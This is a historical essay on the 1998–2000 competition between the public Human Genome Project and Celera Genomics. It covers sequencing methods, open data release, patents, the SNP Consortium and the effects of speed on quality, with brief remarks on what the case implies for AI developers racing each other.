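# How the Human Genome Race Was Defused, and What It Implies for AI Racing

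## The two genome projects and what they were competing for

On 26 June 2000, President Bill Clinton announced at the White House that scientists had completed a first survey of the human genome, a person's full set of DNA. Francis Collins, who led the publicly funded Human Genome Project, and Craig Venter, the president of the company Celera Genomics, spoke after him. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, joined by satellite from London. Clinton praised the "robust and healthy competition" between the public and private teams and promised more cooperation, according to the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000).

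In April, Venter (2000) complained to Congress in *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D* that Collins had likened Celera's future genome to *Mad* magazine, and warned that the public project might sacrifice quality for credit. How this conflict ended has some bearing on the present competition between AI developers. How much depends on what the two sides were fighting over, which takes a little biology to explain.

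### Reading a genome

DNA is a long molecule made of four kinds of chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. The human genome has about 3 billion of these letters, and a gene is a stretch of them that a cell uses as an instruction, usually for making a protein. In 2000 Venter still estimated that humans have 100,000 genes. The DOE Human Genome Program's *Human Genome Project Timeline* gives the later estimate of 20,000 to 25,000.

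Sequencing DNA means finding the order of its letters. No machine of the 1990s could read a chromosome from one end to the other, so laboratories broke the DNA into small fragments and grew copies of each fragment in bacteria. The sequencing machine then used an electric current to draw the copies through a thin tube, which separated them by size, and a laser lit up a coloured dye on each one as it left the tube. The order of the colours gave the order of the letters. Each reading, or "read", was short. *The sequence of the human genome* (Venter, Adams, Myers and colleagues, 2001), which presented Celera's genome, reported 27.3 million reads totalling 14.8 billion letters, or about 540 letters each.

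In assembly, a computer finds reads whose ends overlap and joins them into longer stretches. Because the fragments come from random places, the machines read some letters many times and miss others, so a laboratory has to read several times the length of the genome to catch nearly all of it. Coverage is the average number of reads that include each letter. If the reads fall at random, the chance that they all miss a given letter is roughly e^(−c), where c is the coverage. In January 2000 Celera had 5.3 billion letters of sequence for a genome that it took to be 3.18 billion long, so c was about 1.67. The formula then leaves 19 per cent unread, which matches the 81 per cent that Celera said it had covered. At the 5.11-fold coverage of the 2001 paper, the unread share falls in theory to about 0.6 per cent. Reading the same letter several times also helps to expose mistakes.

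A working draft is a version of the genome with gaps and errors, and often with pieces in unknown order. Finished sequence must meet a much stricter standard, which for the public project was at least 99.99 per cent accuracy in long continuous stretches. On the day of the White House announcement, Collins said that his teams had a map of fragments covering 97 per cent of the genome and had sequenced 85 per cent of this. In early April, Venter had described the public data as more than 500,000 unordered fragments averaging 8,000 letters, and had dismissed "draft" as a word without scientific meaning. He had a motive to criticise a rival's work, but he had a point about the word. There was no agreed test for a complete draft, so both sides had some freedom to choose when to declare one. Even the sequence that the public project declared finished in 2003 left out about 8 per cent of the genome,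 mostly repetitive regions that the methods of the time could not handle.

### Two ways to put the pieces together

Repetition makes assembly hard. Suppose a book contains the sentences "the dog bit the postman" and "the cat bit the fishmonger", and someone cuts the whole text into overlapping strips of three words. The strip "dog bit the" overlaps equally well with "bit the postman" and "bit the fishmonger". No strip contains both the animal and the victim, so you can't tell from the strips alone who bit whom. Human DNA is full of repeats, many of them far longer than a single read, so a computer assembling it may join the wrong pieces or merge two copies of a repeat into one.

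The public project used the clone-by-clone method. Its laboratories first cut the genome into large pieces, copied each piece in bacteria (a piece copied this way is called a clone) and worked out where on the chromosomes it belonged. They then broke up each clone separately, sequenced the fragments and reassembled them. In WHYY's *25 years later* (2025), a radio history of the race, Collins compares this to restoring a shredded *War and Peace* page by page, which is easier than restoring it all at once. A phrase that recurs throughout a book may appear only once on a given page, so there is less doubt about where it belongs. The method took longer because the mapping had to come first.

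Celera used the whole-genome shotgun method, which skips the map, breaks up the entire genome at once and uses a computer to reassemble the pieces. To get across repeats, Celera read both ends of fragments of known length. Someone who knows that "dog" and "postman" came from the two ends of one longer strip can place them together without having read the words between. According to a later assessment, *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*, the fragments were 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 letters long, and their full lengths added up to 39 times the genome, while the letters the machines had read added up to 5.3 times.

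In June 1998 Collins told a House subcommittee that using this method on a human genome would probably leave tens of thousands of gaps. *The Human Genome Project* (U.S. House Committee on Science, 1998) contains his testimony and Venter's reply that experts had said much the same in 1994, when he proposed to sequence a bacterium this way. The National Institutes of Health refused him a grant, but he published the bacterium's genome in 1995 anyway. He told the story again in his last interview, *Craig Venter* (Bryner, 2026). His success with the bacterium was weaker evidence for the human case than he suggested, because a bacterium's genome has few repeated sequences and is more than a thousand times smaller than ours.

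In practice the two methods overlapped. The public laboratories also broke DNA into fragments and reassembled it, one clone at a time. Celera cut the public project's freely available sequence into 550-letter segments and combined them with its own reads to assemble the genome. Using a competitor's data this way is unusual in a race, and it made any claim to have won less clear.

### The people and their paymasters

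Three funders jointly managed the public project. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, took part through its genome institute, which Collins had directed since April 1993. Collins was a physician who had spent years searching for the gene behind cystic fibrosis, and he wanted a sequence so accurate and freely available that nobody would need to repeat that kind of search. His institute made grants to universities and other research centres, so he led a coalition, and he needed Congress to keep paying for it.

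The second funder was the US Department of Energy, which had started genome work in 1986 to understand how radiation affects human biology. Ari Patrinos, an engineer by training, ran its programme. He wanted a strong role for the department's national laboratories and told Congress so, conceding that this was a "parochial" view. The department had also paid Venter's laboratory to sequence two of the first three genomes ever completed, committing the money before the 1995 result. Patrinos therefore belonged to the public project and had a working relationship with its rival.

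The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, joined the public project because of an earlier private bid to sequence the genome. Morgan (2011), who managed the Trust's part of the work, recounts this in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*. An investor named Frederick Bourke was trying to recruit John Sulston, who was sequencing the DNA of a small worm in Cambridge. James Watson, then the head of the NIH programme, alerted the British research council that employed Sulston, and the Trust was then approached. In 1992 the Trust agreed to build what became the Sanger Centre, which Sulston would lead. Sulston and the Trust wanted an international effort with no patents and no privileged early access to the data. In 1996 they helped establish the Bermuda Principles, the public project's rule of releasing new sequence almost immediately. The Trust's money did not come from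 Congress, so a political shift in Washington could not cut it off.

Venter, who died in April 2026 at the age of 79, led the private project. He had left the NIH in 1992 for his own non-profit institute. In May 1998, he and Perkin-Elmer, a maker of sequencing machines later renamed PE Corporation, announced the venture that became Celera. He wanted to prove his method on the human genome and finish years ahead of the public project. Tony White, who ran Perkin-Elmer and was considered a co-founder of Celera, answered to shareholders. WHYY puts the company's initial stake at $300 million. White's company also sold its machines to the public laboratories, as Venter pointed out at the White House, so it stood to profit from a faster race whichever team won.

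### What there was to win

Scientific credit was the most visible prize, and the hardest to divide, since there could be only one first human genome.

Public funding was at stake mainly for Collins and Patrinos. The federal programme had spent about $1.9 billion by June 1998, when Venter and Perkin-Elmer were offering to "substantially complete" the sequence in three years for a tenth of the programme's cost. At the hearing, Congressman Tim Roemer asked whether such an offer justified scaling the programme back. Collins answered that the two plans differed in quality and access. Venter also urged Congress not to cut the budget and to consider raising it. His company planned to use the public data and so had an interest in its continued release, though he may have been acting out of generosity.

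Celera itself planned to earn its income from subscriptions. Venter compared the business to Bloomberg and Lexis-Nexis, which sell organised information along with the tools to search it. By April 2000 five large drug companies had signed up, including Pfizer, Novartis and Amgen. Celera had promised to publish its human sequence free of charge once it was complete, so subscribers were paying for earlier access, software and annotation (notes on where the genes lie and what they do). Free public data reduced the value of the early access. California Healthline's *Human Genome* noted that another company, Incyte, planned to keep all its sequence private, so Celera's policy fell between Incyte's and that of the public project. Some scientists still found it too restrictive. David Haussler, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, turned down an invitation from Celera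 because he objected to charging people to read "the genetic heritage of the human species".

The last prize was patents on genes. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In the 1990s the US patent office granted patents on genes because it considered a DNA molecule isolated from the body to be a new chemical substance. Applicants had to show that their discovery was new, useful and not obvious. Much of the trouble was over usefulness, because machines could produce sequences far faster than biologists could learn what the genes did. Drug companies cared about patents because exclusive rights gave them a chance to earn back the cost of taking a drug through the approval process, which Venter put at $300 million to $800 million.

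Celera said it would seek rights over 100 to 300 medically important genes and license them to more than one company. By the autumn of 1999 it had filed 6,500 provisional patent applications, so critics accused Venter of misleading Congress. A provisional application only secures a filing date, and it lapses unless a full application follows within a year. Venter replied that Celera would narrow the list. He also argued that patents did not hold back research, and cited 721 papers on the breast cancer gene BRCA1 published since it was patented. Research did continue after the patent, but the count doesn't measure how much more there would have been without it.

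President Clinton supported gene patents for discoveries with "substantial and credible uses", according to *President Clinton Announces the Completion of the First Survey* (2000), a White House fact sheet for the June ceremony. The dispute was over how much an applicant should have to know about a gene before patenting it. The Supreme Court did not rule out patents on naturally occurring DNA until 2013.

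### Pace, control and credit

In arguments about AI, racing means working faster or less carefully than one otherwise would because a rival might get there first. Two teams can work on the same problem without racing, and in June 1998 Collins told Congress, "This is not a race." But Lauren Linton, who led the public project's sequencing centre at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, recalled after 25 years that the public side believed it had to finish within a year to keep the genome from being patented. Her account, given to WHYY, fits the definition of racing exactly, and the motive she describes is fear of what the winner would own.

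A rivalry of this kind can be about the pace of the work, control of the results, or credit for them. These are connected because the patent system and scientific culture both reward whoever is first, which gives everyone a reason to hurry. But each can change without the others. Two teams may agree to share the credit and keep working as fast as before, or one may give up its patents while the argument over who came first gets worse. A claim that someone "defused" a race may therefore refer to a change in any of the three.

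In the genome case, hardly anyone wanted the work to go more slowly. Collins told Congress that his goal was to get the sequence soon, and Venter often cited the number of Americans who had died of cancer while the public project was under way. Their complaints were about errors, ownership and recognition. Much of the concern about AI racing is about pace, which a settlement that dealt only with credit would not address.

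### Timeline, 1990 to 2003

Most of these dates come from the DOE Human Genome Program, but the revised target of 1999 comes from The Scientist's *The Long Road to a Complete Human Genome*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1990 | The public project formally begins, with a plan to finish in 15 years. |
| 1992 | Venter leaves the NIH. The Wellcome Trust decides to fund a sequencing centre. |
| April 1993 | Collins takes over the NIH genome programme. |
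| October 1993 | The Sanger Centre formally opens. |
| July 1995 | Venter's institute publishes the first genome of a free-living organism, a bacterium. |
| February 1996 | The public project's laboratories and funders meet in Bermuda and agree on rapid data release. |
| May 1998 | Venter and Perkin-Elmer announce the company that becomes Celera. |
| October 1998 | The public project moves its date for a finished genome from 2005 to 2003. |
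| April 1999 | Drug companies set up the SNP Consortium, a public catalogue of common genetic differences. |
| 1999 | The public project moves its target for a working draft from December 2001 to spring 2000. |
| September 1999 | Celera starts sequencing human DNA. |
| December 1999 | The public project publishes chromosome 22, the first complete human chromosome. |
| March 2000 | Clinton and Blair issue a joint statement on access to genome data. Celera and its academic partners publish the fruit fly genome. |
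| Spring 2000 | Collins and Venter meet privately at Patrinos's house. |
| 26 June 2000 | The two sides make their joint announcement at the White House. |
| February 2001 | The public project publishes its draft in *Nature*, and Celera publishes its own in *Science*. |
| Early 2002 | Venter leaves Celera. |
| April 2003 | The public project declares the human genome finished. |

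## Daily public release of data and the SNP Consortium

Celera planned to make money from data and patents. Two years before the company was founded, the public project had adopted the Bermuda Principles, which reduced the value of both. The scientists who proposed the principles were at first thinking mainly about errors and duplicated work.

### What the laboratories agreed to

About 50 scientists and administrators met at a hotel in Bermuda from 25 to 28 February 1996, with the Wellcome Trust as the main sponsor. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who ran the sequencing centre at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed that everyone release human sequence as the two of them already did. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the practice to the pair's joint work on the worm genome. Worm laboratories shared data long before publication to catch mistakes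 and avoid duplicating work. The American rule of 1992, by contrast, allowed laboratories to hold back human data for six months.

Under the new rule, laboratories were to post unfinished sequence on their own websites once a computer had assembled a stretch of more than 1,000 letters, preferably within a day. They were to send finished sequence, with notes on its features, immediately to the public databases: GenBank in the United States and its partners in Europe and Japan. Sulston and Waterston set the threshold at 1,000 letters because they did not trust shorter assemblies, and the project raised it to 2,000 in 1997.

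The published wording was weaker than its later reputation suggests. In the version on the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, laboratories should release assemblies "as soon as possible", and automatic daily release applies only "in some centres". It has no clause on patents, although the participants had discussed them. Collins's handwritten notes record the view that sequence of unknown function "is not an appropriate subject for patent protection".

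In April 1996 Collins's institute made rapid data release a condition of its sequencing grants and discouraged patents on raw sequence. It could not simply forbid such patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives universities and other recipients of federal money the first right to patent what they invent with that money. The NIH could have sought an exception but never did. Morgan remembers a pledge in Bermuda not to seek patents, but it bound American laboratories only morally, not legally.

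### Resistance and enforcement

Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, favoured open data but boycotted the meeting. He thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was running properly, and he disliked turning a technical question into a moral one. Venter and his colleague Mark Adams argued in *Science* that nightly release might suit some centres but should not be mandatory for all, since nobody would have reviewed the data. Sulston answered that anyone who distrusted the early version could wait for the finished one.

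Governments outside the United States objected to immediate release on commercial grounds. An American inventor could apply for a patent up to a year after a sequence became public. Many other countries allowed no such period, so immediate release could rule out a patent there even on a gene whose function the discoverer had worked out. Germany's research ministry had also promised a group of eight companies three months of privileged access to its scientists' data. In Japan, the funding agency held finished sequence for about three months of checks, and the French research ministry wanted patents in return for its spending.

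The NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing, so they could have completed it without the other countries. This made exclusion a credible threat. In March 1997 Collins and Patrinos wrote to the German ministry that a programme with such restrictions was "not, in fact, participating in the Human Genome Project". André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to refuse a grant of about $12 million unless he could publish his data at once. By early 1998 the ministry had lifted the restriction for its sequencing laboratories. Japan received a similar letter that March and complied through an unwritten understanding. China had to accept daily release to join in 1999.

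Even so, few laboratories released data every day. The Sanger Centre itself was posting weekly in January 1996, and some centres managed only quarterly releases in 1997. But anyone with an internet connection could see who was behind, so the rule needed no inspectors. Holding back data also limited how much of the genome a centre could claim, because from 1997 it could reserve only up to about three times the amount it had released in the previous year.

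### How publication shrinks a rival's prize

Patent offices judge whether an invention is new by comparing it with the "prior art", meaning what is already public. A DNA sequence on a public website is prior art, so someone who later sequences the same DNA can't patent it just for having sequenced it.

This mattered because people were trying to do that. In 1991 the NIH applied for patents on gene fragments that Venter's team had sequenced there, and on the full genes they came from. The patent office rejected the applications in 1992 and the NIH gave up in 1994, but by then private companies were filing similar applications. Also in 1994, the drug company Merck announced that it would pay for Waterston's laboratory to sequence gene fragments and place them in GenBank within 48 hours. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck got no special access, but it no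 longer had to fear that another company would own those fragments and charge for their use.

Sulston (2002) writes in his memoir, in *Playing Politics*, that publication protected "the sequence itself, though not possible future uses of it", so it did not prevent patents on what a gene could be used for. It also blocked a patent only if the public laboratories released the sequence before a company filed. Olson later called the project's approach the worst possible strategy for blocking gene patents, because the laboratories worked through whole chromosomes instead of sequencing the genes first. Venter claimed that nightly release even sped up patenting, presumably because anyone could search the new data for genes and file patents on them.

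A subscriber to a private database pays for whatever the free data lack. In January 2000 Celera's reads covered about 81 per cent of the genome, while the public draft covered about half. If the two overlapped at random, together they covered 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.81), or about 90 per cent, which is the figure Celera announced. A customer who already had the public half for free would credit Celera with about 40 percentage points, though to a casual reader Celera seemed to have contributed 81 and the public project nine. Once the public draft reached 90 per cent, the same Celera reads would add only about eight points.

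The price of a subscription would not necessarily fall that fast, because Celera also sold software and annotation. But the public side was starting to provide these too. In October 1999 the Sanger Centre and the European Bioinformatics Institute put Ensembl online, a free program that annotates the genome automatically.

### The free ride and the rejected licence

Open release lowered the value of Celera's product, but it also lowered the cost of making it. The company did not have to pay the public laboratories for their sequence, and in January 2000 it announced that it would stop sequencing at fourfold coverage instead of the planned tenfold. Celera called the arrangement a "de facto collaboration", while Sulston described it on BBC radio as "a sort of con-job".

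As talks with Celera faltered, Tim Hubbard, the head of sequence analysis at the Sanger Centre, suggested adapting a type of licence from the free software movement, sometimes called "copyleft". It lets anyone use, change and sell a program's code, on condition that every modified version carries the same freedoms. Under Hubbard's version, anyone could use the public sequence for research or products and redistribute it, but could not put new restrictions on its further development or redistribution. Celera would have had to either leave out the public data or let its customers pass on the combined database. Morgan liked the idea, and the Wellcome Trust's head of legal matters drafted a licence.

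The people who ran the public databases strongly opposed the licence. They had spent decades establishing that anyone could use deposited data without conditions, and they feared that other depositors would now want conditions too. They pointed out that Incyte had sold databases containing public data for years without protest. Foreign scientists who had fought their governments over the Bermuda Principles would feel betrayed, and Celera could present the licence as a spoiling tactic.

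The worry about other depositors seems to me the most serious of these, because a shared database is much less useful if researchers must check the terms of each record before combining it with others. The licence would also have added no protection against patents, since a published sequence is prior art whatever its terms of use. Sulston came to agree with the critics, and his side dropped the plan.

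### Ten drug companies pay for a public map

Any two copies of the human genome differ at roughly one letter in a thousand. Most of these differences are single-letter changes known as SNPs (single nucleotide polymorphisms). Drug companies wanted a map of SNPs to study why only some people get a disease or respond to a drug. In May 1998 Celera announced that a catalogue of human variation would be one of its main products, and Incyte and Curagen soon started their own.

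Glaxo Wellcome began talking to its competitors about making one map together, and Morgan offered the Wellcome Trust's money and the Sanger Centre's machines. The SNP Consortium launched publicly on 15 April 1999. The Pink Sheet's *Consortium Commits 10 Companies To Publicize SNP Results* reports that discussions had lasted over a year. Ten drug companies committed $3 million each and the Trust $14 million. According to Russo, in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, the Trust's contribution helped to attract companies that could expect little direct profit. Each company was still getting a $44 million map for $3 million. Two members, Pfizer and Novartis, also subscribed to Celera by April 2000, so they were helping to pay for a free substitute for part of what Celera sold.

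The SNP Consortium's *Program Summary* (1999) gives a target of finding 300,000 SNPs in two years and mapping half of them to a position in the genome. Three of the public project's centres searched for them under contracts with quarterly targets. The Sanger Centre fell so far behind in the autumn of 1999 that it nearly lost its contract.

Members and outsiders were to receive the data at the same time, but the consortium did not release SNPs daily. It planned to withhold each SNP until it was mapped, because earlier release might help someone else to patent it. Until then, the consortium would file provisional patent applications to establish the date of discovery. It would later convert these into statutory invention registrations, a type of US filing that made an invention public without giving anyone the right to exclude others. Mapped SNPs would be released quarterly in the first year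 and monthly in the second. Sulston and Waterston had made rapid release a principle, but the consortium delayed release for the same purpose of keeping the data free of patents.

Ten competitors making a joint plan have to consider US antitrust law, which forbids companies to collude against the public. The consortium called its map "pre-competitive", meaning a basic tool that all the members needed before they competed to develop drugs. Its formal legal protection was limited, although Sulston writes as if this label put the project outside the law on collusion. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1999) records that the consortium disclosed its members and aims on 21 April 1999. In return, under specified circumstances, anyone who won an antitrust case against it could recover only their actual losses, instead of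 the usual three times that amount.

The filing stressed that the map would be free to everyone and would avoid duplicated effort. The project was fairly easy to defend because the companies were agreeing to produce more and charge nothing for it. An agreement among the same ten companies to do less research would have been much harder to justify on those grounds.

By the time the trade journalist Coghill reported on the results, the consortium had found more than 1.5 million SNPs, five times its target, partly because technology had improved and the genome sequence was available.

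### How much was left to fight over

On 26 June 2000 Venter told British television that the number of patents Celera might license to its drug company partners was in "small double digit figures". Sulston compared this with the 6,500 provisional applications of the previous autumn and concluded that open release had changed Celera's business plan, "or at least the spin". The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because Celera had said it would drop most of those applications. The patent office had also raised its standards in the meantime, which Venter welcomed in the same interview.

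Maxson Jones and colleagues consider the contrast between the two sides over patents largely overblown. The public project's own laboratories patented genes, and its leaders expected companies to patent discoveries based on the free sequence. Venter ended up with 15 DNA patents from human genome sequencing, most from his time at his earlier institute. The German ministry, which had stubbornly defended its companies' privileged access, could not trace a single patent to that access. Having the raw sequence early may have been less valuable than either side believed.

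Still, the public scientists had feared that someone would own the raw sequence, and daily release made this much less likely. It also weakened Celera's database business, though not enough to keep large drug companies from subscribing.

Open release probably made the quarrel over credit worse. Public scientists watched Celera use their data while it claimed to be ahead of them. Daily release also became a cause in itself. Collins used it at the 1998 hearing to show Congress why the public project was still needed, and Waterston later doubted that the Bermuda Principles would have had the same impact without Celera. After the hearing, any compromise on access would have deprived the public side of one of its best arguments for funding. The policy also gave the public laboratories the reason to hurry that Linton recalled, since it protected only the data they had already released.

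## How Celera's entry sped up both projects

Collins heard about Venter's plan on Friday 8 May 1998, in an airline lounge at Dulles Airport near Washington. *The Common Thread* (Sulston, 2002) says he learned only there that the commercial partner was Mike Hunkapiller, whose division of Perkin-Elmer made the sequencing machines in almost every genome laboratory. The *New York Times* published the story on Sunday. A few days later, the leaders of the public project held their annual meeting at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, where Venter suggested that they sequence the mouse and leave the human genome to him. James Watson said this was like asking them "to walk into the sea and drown".

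### The threat

Perkin-Elmer was contributing at least $300 million and 230 machines of a new model, the 3700. Each could read 96 samples at once, and Venter expected them to produce 100 million letters a day together. At that rate, covering a genome of 3 billion letters ten times over would take 300 days. The promise to finish in three years was therefore believable if the machines worked, but nobody had yet tested them at this scale.

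Newspapers unfairly compared Venter's target date of 2001 and his price with the public project's date of 2005 and budget of $3 billion. Venter did not plan to close gaps in the sequence by hand, which accounts for at least half the cost of finished sequence, and the $3 billion also paid for the worm, yeast and fly genomes, new technology and research on ethics. Critics of the public project also said it had sequenced only 3 per cent of the human genome halfway through its schedule, but that figure counted only finished sequence, and the total was 13 per cent with unfinished sequence included.

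These corrections were too detailed to help much in Washington. At the House hearing in June, Maynard Olson said of Venter's plan that "what we have is a press release", and predicted that it would leave 100,000 serious gaps. Venter asked the members to judge the public project by its ability to work with newcomers instead of competing with them. The members showed no sign of wanting to end the project's funding, and the trade journalist Seachrist reported that Tim Roemer spoke of "the golden possibility of a public-private partnership". But Collins faced a Republican Congress that might like a genome at no public cost. As late as May 1999, he warned his partners that some people were pressing Congress to shut the public project down.

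### The public project moves its dates

The Wellcome Trust in London responded first. On 13 May 1998 Sulston asked its governors to pay for the Sanger Centre to sequence a third of the human genome instead of a sixth. He had prepared the application before anyone knew of Venter's company, and Michael Morgan at first thought the news would lead the governors to reject it, since they might see no reason to pay for work a company would do anyway. Sulston argued that without a strong international partner the whole project might come under commercial control. The governors doubled his funding that day. When Morgan announced this at Cold Spring Harbor that Friday, he added that the Trust was prepared to fight patents on basic genomic information in court, and the audience gave him a standing ovation.

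In September Collins moved the target date for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003 and promised a working draft of more than 90 per cent of it by 2001. Mark Guyer, one of his senior staff, told Time magazine that the draft "would not have happened had it not been for the Celera announcement".

The push for speed nearly split the international project. Eric Lander, who led genome research at the Whitehead Institute, did not have enough mapped clones to sequence as fast as he wanted, so he proposed that laboratories sequence clones picked at random and map them afterwards. Sulston thought this would wreck the division of chromosomes between countries. In an email headed "Friendly fire", he told Collins that he was in danger of destroying the project, which Venter had failed to do. The quarrel led the heads of the five largest centres to meet in December 1998: the Whitehead, Washington University,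 Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute in California, and the Sanger Centre. Sulston and Waterston offered to supply the others with mapped clones, and Lander accepted on condition that he could go back to random ones if the supply ran short. The group became the G5 and held a conference call every Friday, in which each centre reported its output for the week and forecast the next week's.

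In February 1999 the G5 met in Houston to discuss finishing the draft in little more than a year. Waterston doubted they could. Under the existing plan, about 15 per cent of the genome was already finished and half could be finished by the end of 2000, and he did not want to abandon a method that worked. According to Sulston, his own support for the faster plan settled the matter. In March the NIH set the new target of spring 2000 and awarded $81.6 million over ten months to three centres: $34.9 million to the Whitehead, $33.3 million to Washington University and $13.4 million to Baylor. The Department of Energy put another $40 million into its own institute.

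Celera's date was still 2001. Venter said the new timetable had "nothing to do with reality". Within days the company was also saying that it did not matter who finished first, according to BioCentury's *Celera declares the sequencing race irrelevant* (1999).

Sulston writes that as long as some of the G5 cared about beating Celera, the others had to keep up or lose parts of the genome to faster centres. The contest with Celera thus set off a second one inside the public project. The Sanger Centre had to treble its output in less than a year. By June 2000, NHGRI, Collins's institute, could report that the project had produced more than 60 per cent of its sequence in the previous six months, at 1,000 letters a second. That is about 86 million letters a day, not far short of what Venter had promised from his 230 machines.

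Celera also moved its completion date earlier, partly by using the public data to reduce the amount of sequencing it had to do itself. In January 2000, Venter said the company would definitely finish that year.

### Partners who could not keep up

The March 1999 grants left out five American centres that had taken part in the NIH's pilot programme. Glen Evans, who ran one of them in Texas, told *Science* that it was "kind of upsetting for all of us". Collins had deliberately created two tiers of centres, though he promised another round of funding for the smaller ones.

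The foreign partners learned of the new deadline from the announcement. André Rosenthal, who had fought his own government to get German data released daily, expected to sequence about 7 per cent of the genome. He complained that the Americans and British now gave the impression they did not need him. In Tokyo, Yoshiyuki Sakaki's group had nearly finished part of chromosome 21 and was buying new machines for the draft.

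Collins apologised to all the smaller groups at Cold Spring Harbor in May 1999. The French, German and Japanese groups kept their claims to certain stretches of chromosome, but only as long as they could meet the spring 2000 deadline. Sulston defended the big centres by saying that Venter "would have just walked all over" a project made up of small groups. He may have been right, but his own centre was among those that gained. A year earlier, Mike Smith, who ran a genome centre in Vancouver, had protested to him, "You're not leaving anything for anybody else."

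### The company that sold to both sides

If Celera drove the public project out of business, Perkin-Elmer would control the only company with a human genome to sell. If the public project fought back, it would have to buy 3700s at $300,000 each and a constant supply of the chemicals they used.

The Whitehead ordered 125 machines and the Sanger Centre began with 30. At full price the Whitehead's order would have cost $37.5 million, more than its entire ten-month NIH grant, so it presumably got a discount or had other money. Other companies made similar machines, but most of the public centres tested them and chose the 3700. The division that made it reported sales of over $1 billion in the year after Celera's launch. It would have made some of those sales anyway, because the laboratories had been asking for a replacement for their older machines.

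"The day after we announced Celera, we set off an arms race," Tony White later told *Forbes*. He was boasting after the event, so the remark is weak evidence that he planned the race. Planned or not, the company had an incentive to start one and was unusually well placed to do so. Hunkapiller, who had recruited Venter, attended the May 1998 meeting where the public project worked out its next five-year plan. Each side later accused him of favouring the other.

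### What the hurry did to quality

Before Celera, the public centres usually read each clone to sixfold coverage and then finished it. At the planning meeting in May 1998, most of their leaders accepted roughly threefold coverage for a quick first pass. Threefold coverage leaves about 5 per cent of the letters unread, compared with 0.25 per cent at sixfold, according to the formula e^(−c), where c is the coverage. Collins told *Time* that nobody should be satisfied with a book of life containing "a lot of mistakes or holes", but he also said that many users did not need the project's current accuracy. That was true for someone hunting for a single gene, though it was also a convenient position for the project.

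The quick draft did not make a finished sequence less likely, although Olson had long feared it would. Work on finished sequence continued while the draft's coverage reached sevenfold by June 2000, well above the plan. The chromosome 22 sequence of December 1999 had 11 gaps in its main arm and 545 identified genes, more than half of them previously unknown in humans.

A single case can't show whether competition usually lowers quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A scientist who spends longer on a protein gets a better result but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. Important proteins attract more competitors, so Hill and Stein expected the work on them to be the most rushed.

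The researchers used 20,434 first-time structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on standard quality measures. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure from facts known before the work began, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists completed their structures about two and a half months faster, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

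Quality might be lower for important proteins because they are harder to work on, but adjusting for their size made little difference to the result. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded consortia whose job was to cover as many proteins as possible. These consortia published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall just as steeply with a protein's importance in the consortia, but it fell less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of 0.4 standard deviations to competition, and they consider this a conservative estimate.

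Later work recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but improving a protein structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting again, which costs around $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion.

The public draft of the genome was easier to repair than a whole-genome shotgun assembly with many gaps would have been, because nobody would have known where the smaller pieces of such an assembly belonged. The laboratories still had the mapped clones and could add new reads to the old ones, so most of the work on the draft also counted towards the finished version. The main drawback was that finished sequence came later than it might have under Waterston's plan.

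Scientists may also hurry more than the risk of being scooped warrants. *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (Kellogg Insight, 2025) describes a related study in which Hill and Stein asked 877 structural biologists about that risk. The biologists put it at 27 per cent on average, but the real figure was 3 per cent. They expected the loser's paper to get 59 per cent fewer citations, but it got 21 per cent fewer. The fear of patents was different, because a patent can shut the loser out altogether.

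### The 90 per cent claim

On 10 January 2000 Celera announced that it had sequenced 90 per cent of the human genome and found about 97 per cent of all human genes. Its share price rose from $186 to $258.

The 90 per cent figure was calculated by combining the public data with the 81 per cent of the genome that Celera's reads had covered. Sulston gives Celera's coverage as 1.75-fold, which would raise the 81 per cent to 83 per cent (1 − e^(−1.75)) but hardly change the total.

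Sulston thought the sum was probably about right, but it included letters that had been read only once. At a coverage of 1.75, the machines would have read about 52 per cent of the letters at least twice and 30 per cent only once (1.75 × e^(−1.75)), so for that 30 per cent Celera had no second reading of its own to reveal mistakes.

Celera's reads also formed a great many separate stretches. It had nearly 10 million reads of about 540 letters each. A read is the last one in its stretch if no other read starts before it ends, and the chance of this is again e^(−1.75), or 17 per cent. That makes about 1.7 million stretches, averaging some 1,500 letters. The real number would have been higher, since a computer needs a reasonable overlap to join two reads safely. Most human genes are much longer than 1,500 letters, so Celera could have a fragment of nearly every gene but hardly any complete ones.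 According to Travis's *Firm nears completion of human genome*, Venter acknowledged that Celera had assembled only a small number of complete genes, and full assembly was still some months away.

Outsiders could not check Celera's progress, because the company had neither released its data nor submitted them to a journal. The public project's sequence was open to anyone, and so were its delays. Sulston believed this difference in openness helped make Celera look further ahead than it was.

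Similar confusion had arisen in the autumn of 1999, when both sides announced within a month of each other that they had sequenced a billion letters. Smaglik explained in *A Billion Base Pairs, Times Two* that it was hard to say who was ahead, because the public laboratories were placing finished clones on a map while Celera still had fragments to match. In April 2000 Venter told Congress that Celera had finished sequencing one person's genome, but The Independent pointed out that the company had yet to put the letters in order.

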